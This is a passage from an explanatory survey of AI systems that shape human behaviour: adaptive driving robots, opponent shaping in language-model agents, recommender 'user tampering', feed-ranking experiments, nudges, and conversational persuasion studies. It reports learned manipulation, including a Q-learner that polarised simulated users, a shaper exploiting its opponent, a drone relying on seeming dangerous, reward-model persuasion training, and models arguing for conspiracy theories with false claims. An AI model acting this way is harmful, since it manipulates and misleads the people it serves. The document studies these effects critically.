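The first equation gives the person's action $a_H$ from the situation $s$ and their current strategy $z$, such as driving defensively. The second describes how that strategy changes in response to the robot's action $a_R$, following rules $\phi$ such as "slow down if the car merges". The third lets the rules change too, so after several merges the same driver may start speeding up to close the gap.

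The robot can see the cars but not $z$ or $\phi$. It keeps a probability for each possible value, updates those probabilities as it watches the person, and chooses actions for their effect on both current and later encounters. Older methods are special cases of this model that leave out the third equation. A car using the full model might skip a merge today because the driver would learn to resist if it merged too often.

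Sagheb and colleagues tested the 2025 framework on 20 people in a driving simulator. Each person encountered each of three controllers 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, for 180 encounters per person. One controller used the older Stackelberg method, another added random noise to it, and the third used the full framework.

The full framework held people back more than either alternative in both settings, and earned the car more reward. It also led to fewer collisions at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy controller on the highway. In a survey, participants rated the car using it as harder to predict and said they had to change their own driving more.

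This is good evidence that modelling how people adapt can prolong influence over dozens of encounters. It is weaker evidence that this influence is desirable, because the car's goal was to slow down people who were trying to make progress. The framework has been tried with only one person at a time, and each extra driver adds hidden quantities to track.

### Opponent shaping

Researchers who train groups of AI systems had faced a similar problem earlier. When two programs learn by playing each other, each usually treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. In opponent shaping, a learner instead acts to change what the other learns.

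Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), which appeared at a conference in 2018. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) gives the quantity that the first learner tries to minimise:

$$L_1\big(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} L_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)\big)$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the adjustable settings of the two learners' policies, $L_1$ and $L_2$ are their losses (lower is better), and $\eta$ is the size of the second learner's updates. The expression after the comma is the second learner's settings after its next update. That update depends on $\theta_1$, so the first learner can steer it by adjusting its own policy. Sadigh's planner calculates how a driver will respond to the car, while LOLA calculates how the first learner's policy will affect what another program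 learns.

The standard test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For example, two players might each score 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. Defecting scores more in any single round, so learners that ignore each other's learning end up with 1 each.

Two LOLA learners tend to arrive at tit-for-tat, cooperating after the other player cooperates and defecting after it defects. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects scores 5 once and then 1 per round, while one who always cooperates scores 3 per round. The partner therefore learns to cooperate, even though both programs are maximising only their own scores.

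LOLA has to assume how the other program learns, and it looks only one update ahead. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA's agents as "arrogant", because each assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt in return. Sadigh's simplified driver model makes a similar assumption, that the driver reacts to the car but never tries to train it.

Later methods removed some of these limits. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes how M-FOS, a 2022 method, treats a series of games as one longer game. The opponent updates its policy between games, and M-FOS learns from experience how to steer those updates, without needing to know the opponent's learning rule. SHAPER, from 2024, does this with a single neural network instead of two levels of agent.

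Garcia Segura and colleagues then extended the idea to language models. Two copies of a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, played games of 20 rounds. One copy, an ordinary learner, updated after every game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games and received a running count of past outcomes. When both copies were ordinary learners, they settled into mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper steered its opponent into outcomes the shaper could exploit in that game and in two other competitive games. In cooperative games, shaping raised the players' combined payoff.

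The same technique can therefore lead a partner to cooperate or to be exploited, depending on the game and the reward. The learners in these experiments were programs that updated on a fixed schedule. People don't learn on a fixed schedule, and nobody can observe their learning rule directly, so the 2025 driving framework has to infer $\phi$ from their behaviour.

### The advantage of seeming dangerous

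Sagheb and colleagues had proposed a simpler remedy in 2022, which was to make the robot harder to predict. They considered adding random noise to its actions, rewarding it for varying its movements, and rewarding it for keeping the person unsure of its goals. The last of these changes the robot's total reward to:

$$\sum_t r_R^t + \lambda\, H(b)$$

$b$ is the person's estimated belief about whether the robot is trying to avoid collisions, $H(b)$ is the entropy of that belief, which measures uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that uncertainty in the robot's reward. If the person is 99% sure that the robot will avoid hitting them, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. If they think the chances are even, it is 1 bit, the maximum. The robot therefore gets the most reward when people are completely unsure whether it is trying to avoid hitting them.

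A little doubt is enough to make braking the better choice for the driver in the earlier example. She had learned that holding her speed was safe and worth 10 points, against 5 for braking. If she now thinks there is a probability $q$ that the car will not back off, holding her speed is worth $10(1-q) - 50q$, which falls below 5 once $q$ passes about 8%.

The researchers tested this approach with a drone and 11 people who walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks. An ordinary drone gave way whenever a person came within a set distance, while an unpredictable one switched at random between giving way early and late. Over 25 crossings with each drone, the unpredictable one spent significantly less time backing up. The ordinary drone backed up more in its last eight crossings than in its first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 2025 paper presents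 the same experiment as a simplified version of its framework, so it is not a second confirmation.

Both drones' reward functions penalised collisions, so any fear that the unpredictable one was not designed to avoid hitting people was unfounded. The experiment did not establish whether people had this fear or waited only because they could not judge the timing.

In the 2025 simulations, a simulated driver became more aggressive if the autonomous car merged in front of them too often, but became defensive again after a crash. A planner that looks far enough ahead can therefore gain from a crash, and only the collision penalty counts against it. The full framework crashed less than the older method, but that result depends on the size of the penalty and on how well the planner predicts people.

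### When assertive driving becomes intimidation

Every merge relies to some extent on the other driver not wanting to crash, so relying on that cannot be what makes a manoeuvre intimidating. A car that always yields causes trouble too. Sagheb and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper that people may learn to drive aggressively around it.

A useful test is whether the manoeuvre would still work on a driver who knew the car's rule. Suppose a car signals, moves over slowly and backs off if nobody makes room. A driver who knows this may still let it in, because braking gently is little trouble for her. The drone that switches at random would probably lose much of its advantage if people knew that it always gave way in time. To the extent that the drone works by making people afraid of being hit, it relies on a threat, and theories of manipulation have to account for that kind of pressure.

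However, knowing the rule does not always help. The car that Wang and colleagues simulated goes on to brake in front of a driver who wants to go fast, to get the driver to move to the other lane. The researchers say this helps the driver, who ends up in a faster lane. But even a driver who understood the plan perfectly would be stuck behind the car until a gap appeared. The objection here is that the car slows the driver down and takes away the option of going fast in the original lane.

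Counting the other driver's score would catch some of these cases. In the merging table, the two scores add up to 14 if the car merges and 12 if it waits, so merging is better even with both people counted equally. If merging were worth only 6 to the car, the total for merging would fall to 11, and a car that counted both scores would wait. A car that counted only its own score would still merge, since 6 is more than 2.

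People also seem to prefer a car that responds to them. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared three cars at ambiguous intersections in virtual reality: one always yielded, one never did, and one adjusted to the other driver as people usually do. Participants had better experiences with the responsive car. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026), another simulator study, found that drivers accelerated differently around yielding, non-yielding and responsive cars. The style a company chooses for its fleet therefore affects, to some extent, how people nearby drive.

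## Feeds and nudges that change what people choose

A feed changes what people read, and sometimes what they want, by showing them some posts before others.

### How a feed scores posts

A recommender is software that picks items for a person from a much larger stock. On a social media platform, it gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere, and predicts how likely the user is to respond to each one in various ways. It then ranks the posts by a weighted sum of those predictions:

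$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(i)$$

Here $p_k(i)$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $k$ on post $i$, such as liking it or replying, and $w_k$ is the weight the operator gives that action. A video service can add the predicted minutes watched to the same sum.

The weights a feed gives to predicted reactions can affect its ranking more than the predictions themselves. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. For a post insulting her political party, the chances are 3% and 2%. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235 and the insult scores 0.03 + 0.54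 = 0.57, so the insult ranks first even though she is more than three times as likely to like the photo.

*Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* lists four bases for choosing what to recommend: the tastes of similar users, general popularity, the user's own preferences and past actions, and an objective toward which the recommendations nudge people.

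Ranking a feed by engagement serves people's current tastes only to the extent that their reactions reveal those tastes. Epstein's team asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to them. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The values that the algorithm moved up the feed correlated negatively with people's stated values, at −0.15.

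Replies may explain the difference. People tended to like and repost things that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched less well, and those that Democrats replied to went slightly against their stated values. Epstein and colleagues hypothesise that people reply in order to argue, and that the algorithm counts each reply as a sign of interest and shows them more posts to argue with. Their data on individual reactions are limited, with only 961 labelled reactions from 149 people. The hypothesis is consistent with an audit of the same platform, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, in which Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found that ranking by engagement promoted emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side, compared with newest-first order. Users said such posts made them feel worse.

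### How ranking can change a taste

Suppose a feed shows one post per round to a person with two interests, cooking and politics. At first, she clicks on 50% of the cooking posts she sees and 40% of the political ones. Each political post she sees makes her 10 percentage points more likely to click on the next political post, up to a limit of 80%. Cooking posts don't change her tastes. The numbers are invented.

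| Round | Chance of a click if the feed always shows cooking | Total expected clicks | Chance of a click if the feed always shows politics | Total expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

A system that looks one round ahead shows cooking every time. One that plans for six rounds shows politics from the start and gets fewer clicks at first, but ends up with a total of 3.8 clicks instead of 3.0. By then the person prefers politics, so anyone who checked the feed against her clicks in round 6 would conclude that it suited her well.

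A short-sighted system can change tastes too. If cooking posts also grew more appealing with exposure, the one-round system would show cooking because it started slightly ahead, and would widen that lead each time. The six-round system picks the taste that will yield the most over all six rounds and cultivates it, while the one-round system reinforces whichever taste is already ahead.

### User tampering

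Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied whether a learning system would find such a plan by itself. They start from the fact that a platform records clicks but not the reasons for them. For example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The platform has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

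A recommender system can't directly observe a person's interests, but its recommendations can change them. Those interests affect later clicks, which the system is rewarded for. A system whose reward includes future clicks therefore has an incentive to change a person's interests whenever the new ones are easier to satisfy.

By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations could not change people's interests. The six-round system in the table meets this definition because, if the person's tastes were fixed, politics would stay at 40% and no amount of planning would make it the better choice. The one-round system does not meet it, even if its recommendations shift the person's tastes.

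The researchers then built a simulation in which a recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They trained the recommender on five simulated users. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing items and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Tastes changed only when a partisan user saw material from the opposing side, which made that user more likely to click on material from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

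The recommender used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, it learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing items to identify the user's leanings. It then showed mostly right-wing items that the user was unlikely to click on. By the second half, the user had moved further left, and the recommender showed mostly left-wing items. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on the centrist user, whose tastes could not be shifted by anything it showed. It treated partisan users who were not in its training the same way as the original ones.

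This can increase total clicks. Showing the strong-left user eight right-wing items instead of left-wing ones loses 8 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 2.4 expected clicks. But if that moves the user to the 75% limit, fifteen left-wing items later bring in 15 × (0.75 − 0.4) = 5.25 extra clicks.

The learned policy earned only slightly more reward than a simpler one that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this to mean that safer policies can do about as well, yet training kept producing the manipulative one. The comparison is a little unfair to the learned policy, because ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side, so the simpler policy also polarised its users by accident.

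The simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm will find and use a way of changing people if one exists, but not that one does exist, because the researchers wrote the polarising rule themselves. They based it on earlier research, but the evidence about real people is mixed. Piccardi and colleagues note that field experiments that showed people more content from the other party have found both rises and falls in polarisation. Simulated users also have no friends, jobs or other sources of news to shift their tastes in another direction.

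The choice of algorithm also matters. Simple Q-learning will find the best policy in a small problem if it trains for long enough. Large platforms need versions built on neural networks, which are not guaranteed to find the best policy and might settle on a harmless one instead. Proposals to penalise a system for shifting preferences are also hard to carry out, because they require distinguishing changes the system caused from those that would have happened anyway.

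### Experiments on real feeds

Evidence from real people comes from experiments that changed the feed for some users but not others. Most measured affective polarisation, meaning hostility toward the other party and its supporters, often on a 0-to-100 warmth scale.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) is the final published version of the experiment on X that moved hostile political posts up or down. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party, and the software moved posts that showed at least four. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) expanded the browser-extension method to three platforms and five rankers. Two rankers promoted posts with qualities such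 as compassion and reasoning, and one also demoted toxic posts. Two others replaced political posts with either posts likely to interest both parties or posts that contradicted party stereotypes. The fifth inserted news from a balanced list of outlets.

William Brady's team at Northwestern University ran its own feeds around the 2024 US election on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. The team compared a feed ranked by engagement with a newest-first feed and one that limited the reach of extreme users (Northwestern University, *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content*, 2026). To test X's algorithm, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid users to switch it on or off (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

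The best-known null results come from two earlier experiments around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut by about a third the share of posts users saw from friends, pages and groups with their own political leaning.

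| Experiment | People and duration | Effect on attitudes | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X; 10 days, 7 of them with a changed feed | Feelings toward the other party 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 colder with more | No significant change in likes, reposts or time spent |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, Reddit and X; six months | Gap between feelings toward own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller | Minutes per day: −0.37 on Facebook, −0.2 on Reddit, +0.32 on X |
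| Northwestern University | 2,000 on Bluesky; eight weeks | Engagement ranking made users see their network as more hostile to the other party | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X; seven weeks | Algorithm on: more conservative views on policy and news. Off: no significant change | Algorithm on: more use of X and more conservative accounts followed. Off: no significant change |
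| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users; three months | No significant change | Much less time on the platforms |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 on Facebook; three months | No measurable change on eight measures | Fewer reactions to like-minded content in total, but more per post seen |

The attitude changes are real but small, and the estimates are rough. For the X users who saw fewer hostile posts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Cutting hostile posts by 91% and raising them by 23% produced changes of similar size, but the intervals are too wide to infer much about how the effect grows with larger changes to the feed. Anger and sadness changed by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale while people were scrolling, but the researchers could no longer detect a difference in the survey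 afterwards.

Stray's team tested ten outcomes and found significant changes in three. If no ranker had any effect and the ten tests were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one result passing the usual 5% threshold. The polarisation result passed only that threshold, so it calls for some caution. But all five rankers shifted polarisation in the same direction, which is harder to explain by chance. Part of the reduction in polarisation came from people feeling cooler toward their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

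Both teams put the effect at roughly two and a half to three years' worth of the recent decades' rise in American polarisation. This comparison gives a sense of scale, but it does not mean the experiments undid three years of change. Piccardi's team surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, and Stray's team ran its final survey while the rankers were still running, so neither measured the effect after the old feed had been back for a while.

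In the shorter experiments, people's own posting barely changed, even when what they saw changed a great deal. When posts were ranked by engagement, Bluesky users saw about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it, but they did not post or share differently.

The experiments also cast doubt on the assumption that a company must lose users to make its feed less divisive. After the election, Bluesky users enjoyed the platform more when the feed limited extreme users than when it ranked posts by engagement. With Stray's rankers, users spent slightly less time on two platforms and somewhat more on X. But they reported a slightly worse experience overall, mainly because of the rankers that added news and challenged stereotypes. Participants used these feeds only on desktop computers, while most people read social media on their phones, so a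 company that changed the feed on all devices might see larger effects in either direction.

### Why the 2020 studies found no effect on attitudes

The 2020 experiments took something away from people who had used Facebook's algorithm for years, and Gauthier's experiment suggests why that matters. At the start, 76% of its participants used X's algorithmic feed and 24% used the newest-first feed. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two.

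Switching the algorithm on for people who started with the newest-first feed moved an overall index of their political views 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to rank issues such as inflation, immigration and crime as priorities, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the algorithm off for people who started with it changed none of these measures.

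This is probably because the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed them more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations, and some users began to follow conservative activists. Those accounts stayed in their feeds whatever the setting. The researchers checked what people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm would have seen in newest-first order. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning off the algorithm does not undo the follows, so an experiment that only turns it off can miss influence it has already had.

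This explanation has weaknesses. The result for switching the algorithm on comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the newest-first feed, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. Most of the shift also came from Republicans and independents. Switching the algorithm on did not change affective polarisation, so persistent follows cannot explain why Piccardi's team changed it and the 2020 teams did not.

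The content each team changed explains that better. On Facebook, newest-first order brought in more political and untrustworthy posts, but also fewer uncivil posts and more from moderate friends, and these changes could cancel out. Nyhan's team demoted everything from like-minded sources, but only about 7% of the posts the typical Facebook user saw were political, so most of what the team demoted was probably family news and hobbies. Piccardi's team targeted only hostile posts, in feeds that were about a third political.

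The results also conflict less than the headlines suggest. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Stray's team found an average effect of 0.027 on its polarisation index, less than a quarter of that, which Nyhan's experiment could easily have missed. The studies are consistent with the view that changing a feed for a few months moves attitudes slightly, and does so more reliably when the change targets particular content. They don't show what years of the same feed would do, or what would happen if a platform changed the feed for everyone and politicians and journalists adjusted their posts.

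### Defaults, reminders, order and friction

Moving a post down a feed is a nudge that reduces the attention the post gets, because people read from the top and stop when they get bored or run out of time.

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. X shows its algorithmic feed by default, and users have to switch to see the newest posts first. This may be one reason three quarters of Gauthier's participants were using the algorithmic feed, though some no doubt preferred it. Defaults can work because changing a setting takes effort, because people take the default as a recommendation, or because they never notice they have a choice.

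A reminder helps people do what they already mean to do, such as taking a pill or paying a bill, and it works only if they notice it. Friction adds a small effort, such as a prompt that makes careless sharing slightly harder by asking whether someone has read an article before they share it. A subscription that takes one click to start and six screens to cancel uses friction against the customer, and at some point the added effort is too great to call a nudge. Whether an operator should have to tell people about any of these techniques is a question of consent.

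### How much nudges achieve

Estimates of the average effect of nudges vary by a factor of ten. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens, Herberz and colleagues combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found an average effect of 0.43 on Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to roughly 69%. Nudges that changed the structure of a choice, such as defaults, worked better than those that gave information or reminded people of their intentions.

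Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so the average effect in published studies is too high. After correcting for this, they estimated an average effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. An effect of 0.04 would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 52%. They also found that results varied widely between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does almost nothing.

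Suppose 20% of people normally sign up for a scheme, and researchers send a nudge to 100 people and nothing to another 100. The difference between the groups has to reach about 12 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the nudge adds 1.4 points, the result can be significant only if chance inflates the effect to more than eight times its true size. If journals publish only significant results, the published trials will greatly overstate the nudge's effect.

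The best check on such a correction is a set of trials with no failures left out. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers such a set: 126 trials, involving 23 million people, by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. The average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, an 8% increase over the rate without it. In trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

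On Cohen's scale, the nudge units' 1.4 points is about 0.05, very close to Maier's corrected figure. Two quite different methods therefore produced similar results, which suggests that the typical nudge has a small effect and that the larger average in the published literature is a poor guide for anyone planning to use one. A small effect can still be worth having. If a reworded letter costs nothing extra and reaches a million people, a 1.4-point increase would bring in 14,000 more responses. The feed experiments produced effects of roughly similar size, and a large platform reaches far more people than any government letter.

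### Nudges that adapt to each person

The nudges in those trials were mostly fixed, with everyone in a group getting the same letter or default. The legal scholar Karen Yeung argued in *'Hypernudge': Big Data as a mode of regulation by design* (2017) that software had created a more powerful kind. A hypernudge uses data about a person to change the options they see, and keeps changing them as the person responds. The operator also collects the responses, and can use them for other purposes or adjust the system for everyone based on trends across the population. An app that learned when someone tends to give in to dessert, and offered them a discount just before then, would be a hypernudge. A personalised feed is the most familiar example.

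Personalisation can raise the average effect only if different people respond to different nudges and the system can tell which nudge works for whom. Suppose one reminder raises take-up by 4 percentage points in half the population and has no effect on the other half, while a second reminder raises it by 4 points only in that other half. Sending everyone the same reminder gains 2 points on average. Matching every person correctly gains 4, but matching 60% of people correctly gains 2.4, only 0.4 points more than without personalisation.

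Matching messages to individuals is hard because each person supplies little data. To tell reliably that someone responds to one message 20% of the time and to another 24%, a system would have to send that person about 1,700 of each. It therefore has to use data from people who seem similar. Feeds get more data per person, since a heavy user may react to hundreds of posts a day, while a tax office writes to each person once a year.

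In a recent test of a personalised nudge, one of Stray's five rankers added news posts matched to the topics each user already saw, up to 15% of the feed. Polarisation fell by 0.044 standard deviations, the largest drop of the five, but users learned no more about the news and reported a slightly worse experience. Everyone in that group got matched news, so the test leaves unclear whether the matching helped or any balanced news would have worked as well.

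A medical trial has a similar gap. In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (2024), Lauffenburger and colleagues sent text messages to people with diabetes and let a learning system choose the content based on each patient's earlier responses. Electronic pill bottles recorded whether the 60 participants took their medicine. Adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher than in a control group, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 27.1. The control group got no messages, so the gain combines the effect of receiving messages with the effect of personalizing them. Separating the two would require a third group that received the same messages in random order.

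## Assistants that persuade in conversation

Unlike a feed, which chooses among existing posts, an assistant built on a language model can write a new message for one person, read the reply and change its approach. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved people's political views 41% to 52% further than a 200-word message from the same model.

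Earlier assistants were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared the two directly and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Newer models are more persuasive than people.

### The contest with expert persuaders

The Save the Children experiment was the last of four in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

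To give the humans a better chance, the researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000, ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public to find the most persuasive, and let champion debaters choose the issues.

| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Shift in agreement compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week ahead; typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
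| Top tenth of the tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | An instruction to supply information | about 12.9 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups. The team also estimated a separate effect for each debater and member of the public, and none exceeded the AI average.

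The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI model that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the model would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement of 1 point was not statistically significant.

### Speed and quantity

The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI models wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, their lead over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

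The likely reason is that a faster writer can fit in more factual claims. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, so people seem to respond to the number of claims whether or not they are true.

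This explanation is incomplete. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to each debater's conversations, a rise of 54%, which implies a total of four or five. The restricted models made more than twice as many claims and did no better, so the debaters' claims must have been more effective, or the debaters made up the difference in some other way. The restriction also changed speed and length together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

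### What training and prompting add

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 models persuaded 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points of persuasion. The later training that turns a raw model into a product could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

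The team also trained models to persuade. It used 56,283 conversations to train a scoring model to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn, the assistant drafted at least 12 replies and sent the highest-scoring one. This raised the average opinion shift for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained about 0.6 points on average. A group with little money could copy the method, although the scoring model here was a version of GPT-4o.

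The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A model told to focus on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, while one told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them 8.3. Instructions based on psychological theories, such as appealing to the person's own moral values, sometimes worked less well than just telling the model to be persuasive.

The gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. In fact-checking, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate when it followed the information instruction, compared with 78% when it followed others. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

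### Tailoring a message to the person

Many people fear that an assistant could use personal data to find the one argument that works on a particular person. The best-known evidence comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), in which 820 people debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved toward its position were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans. If 30% of people moved after debating a human, for example, about 44% would move after debating GPT-4 with that information. Without the information, the odds were 21.3% higher than in human debates, which was not statistically significant. Both figures compare GPT-4 with humans, so the fact that only one is significant does not establish that the information itself made a difference. The estimates are also rough, with about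 150 debates per group.

In the much larger 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared tailored and untailored models directly. They gave the tailored models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than 1 point.

This suggests that microtargeting is a minor factor in political argument, at least with the data tested so far. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that it is better to ask which kind of tailoring works, since a system that can adapt can do everything a fixed one can and more. An assistant with no prior data on a person also learns a good deal from their replies, so prior data may add less.

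### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act on it appear to need different methods. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which meant giving a name and email address on a separate website. A persuasive chat with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

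Instructing the assistant to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the techniques raised signing most, by 23.7 points. Opinions changed most among people who did not already support the cause. Signing rose most among existing supporters, and the chat seems to have prompted them to do something they already favoured.

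Across the 15 versions of the chat in the first experiment, the effect on opinions barely correlated with the effect on signing. Fifteen versions are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, positive or negative. Even so, how far a model shifts opinions may be a poor guide to how much money it would raise or how many votes it would win.

The donation experiment's estimate that the model was about three times as effective as canvassers is imprecise, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Dividing the model's 21.3 pence by those limits gives a ratio from about 2 to 14. The difference between the two effects, 14.7 pence, is more certain, with a range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

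### Arguing for things that are false

If people respond to the number of claims more than to their truth, an assistant should be able to spread a falsehood about as well as it corrects one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. In most of the experiments, the model was allowed to lie. An automated check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

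| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Truth had no consistent advantage on average, but it more often produced large shifts. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. After hearing the case against, people were also much less willing to post in favour of the theory on social media, while hearing the case for it had little effect on what they would post.

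Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and left its effectiveness at correcting them almost unchanged. This was partly because the model declined to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often argued against it instead. When it did comply, it was only 64% as effective as without the instruction. The versions with and without the instruction ran in separate experiments, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one, but the similar results for correction suggest that the groups were similar.

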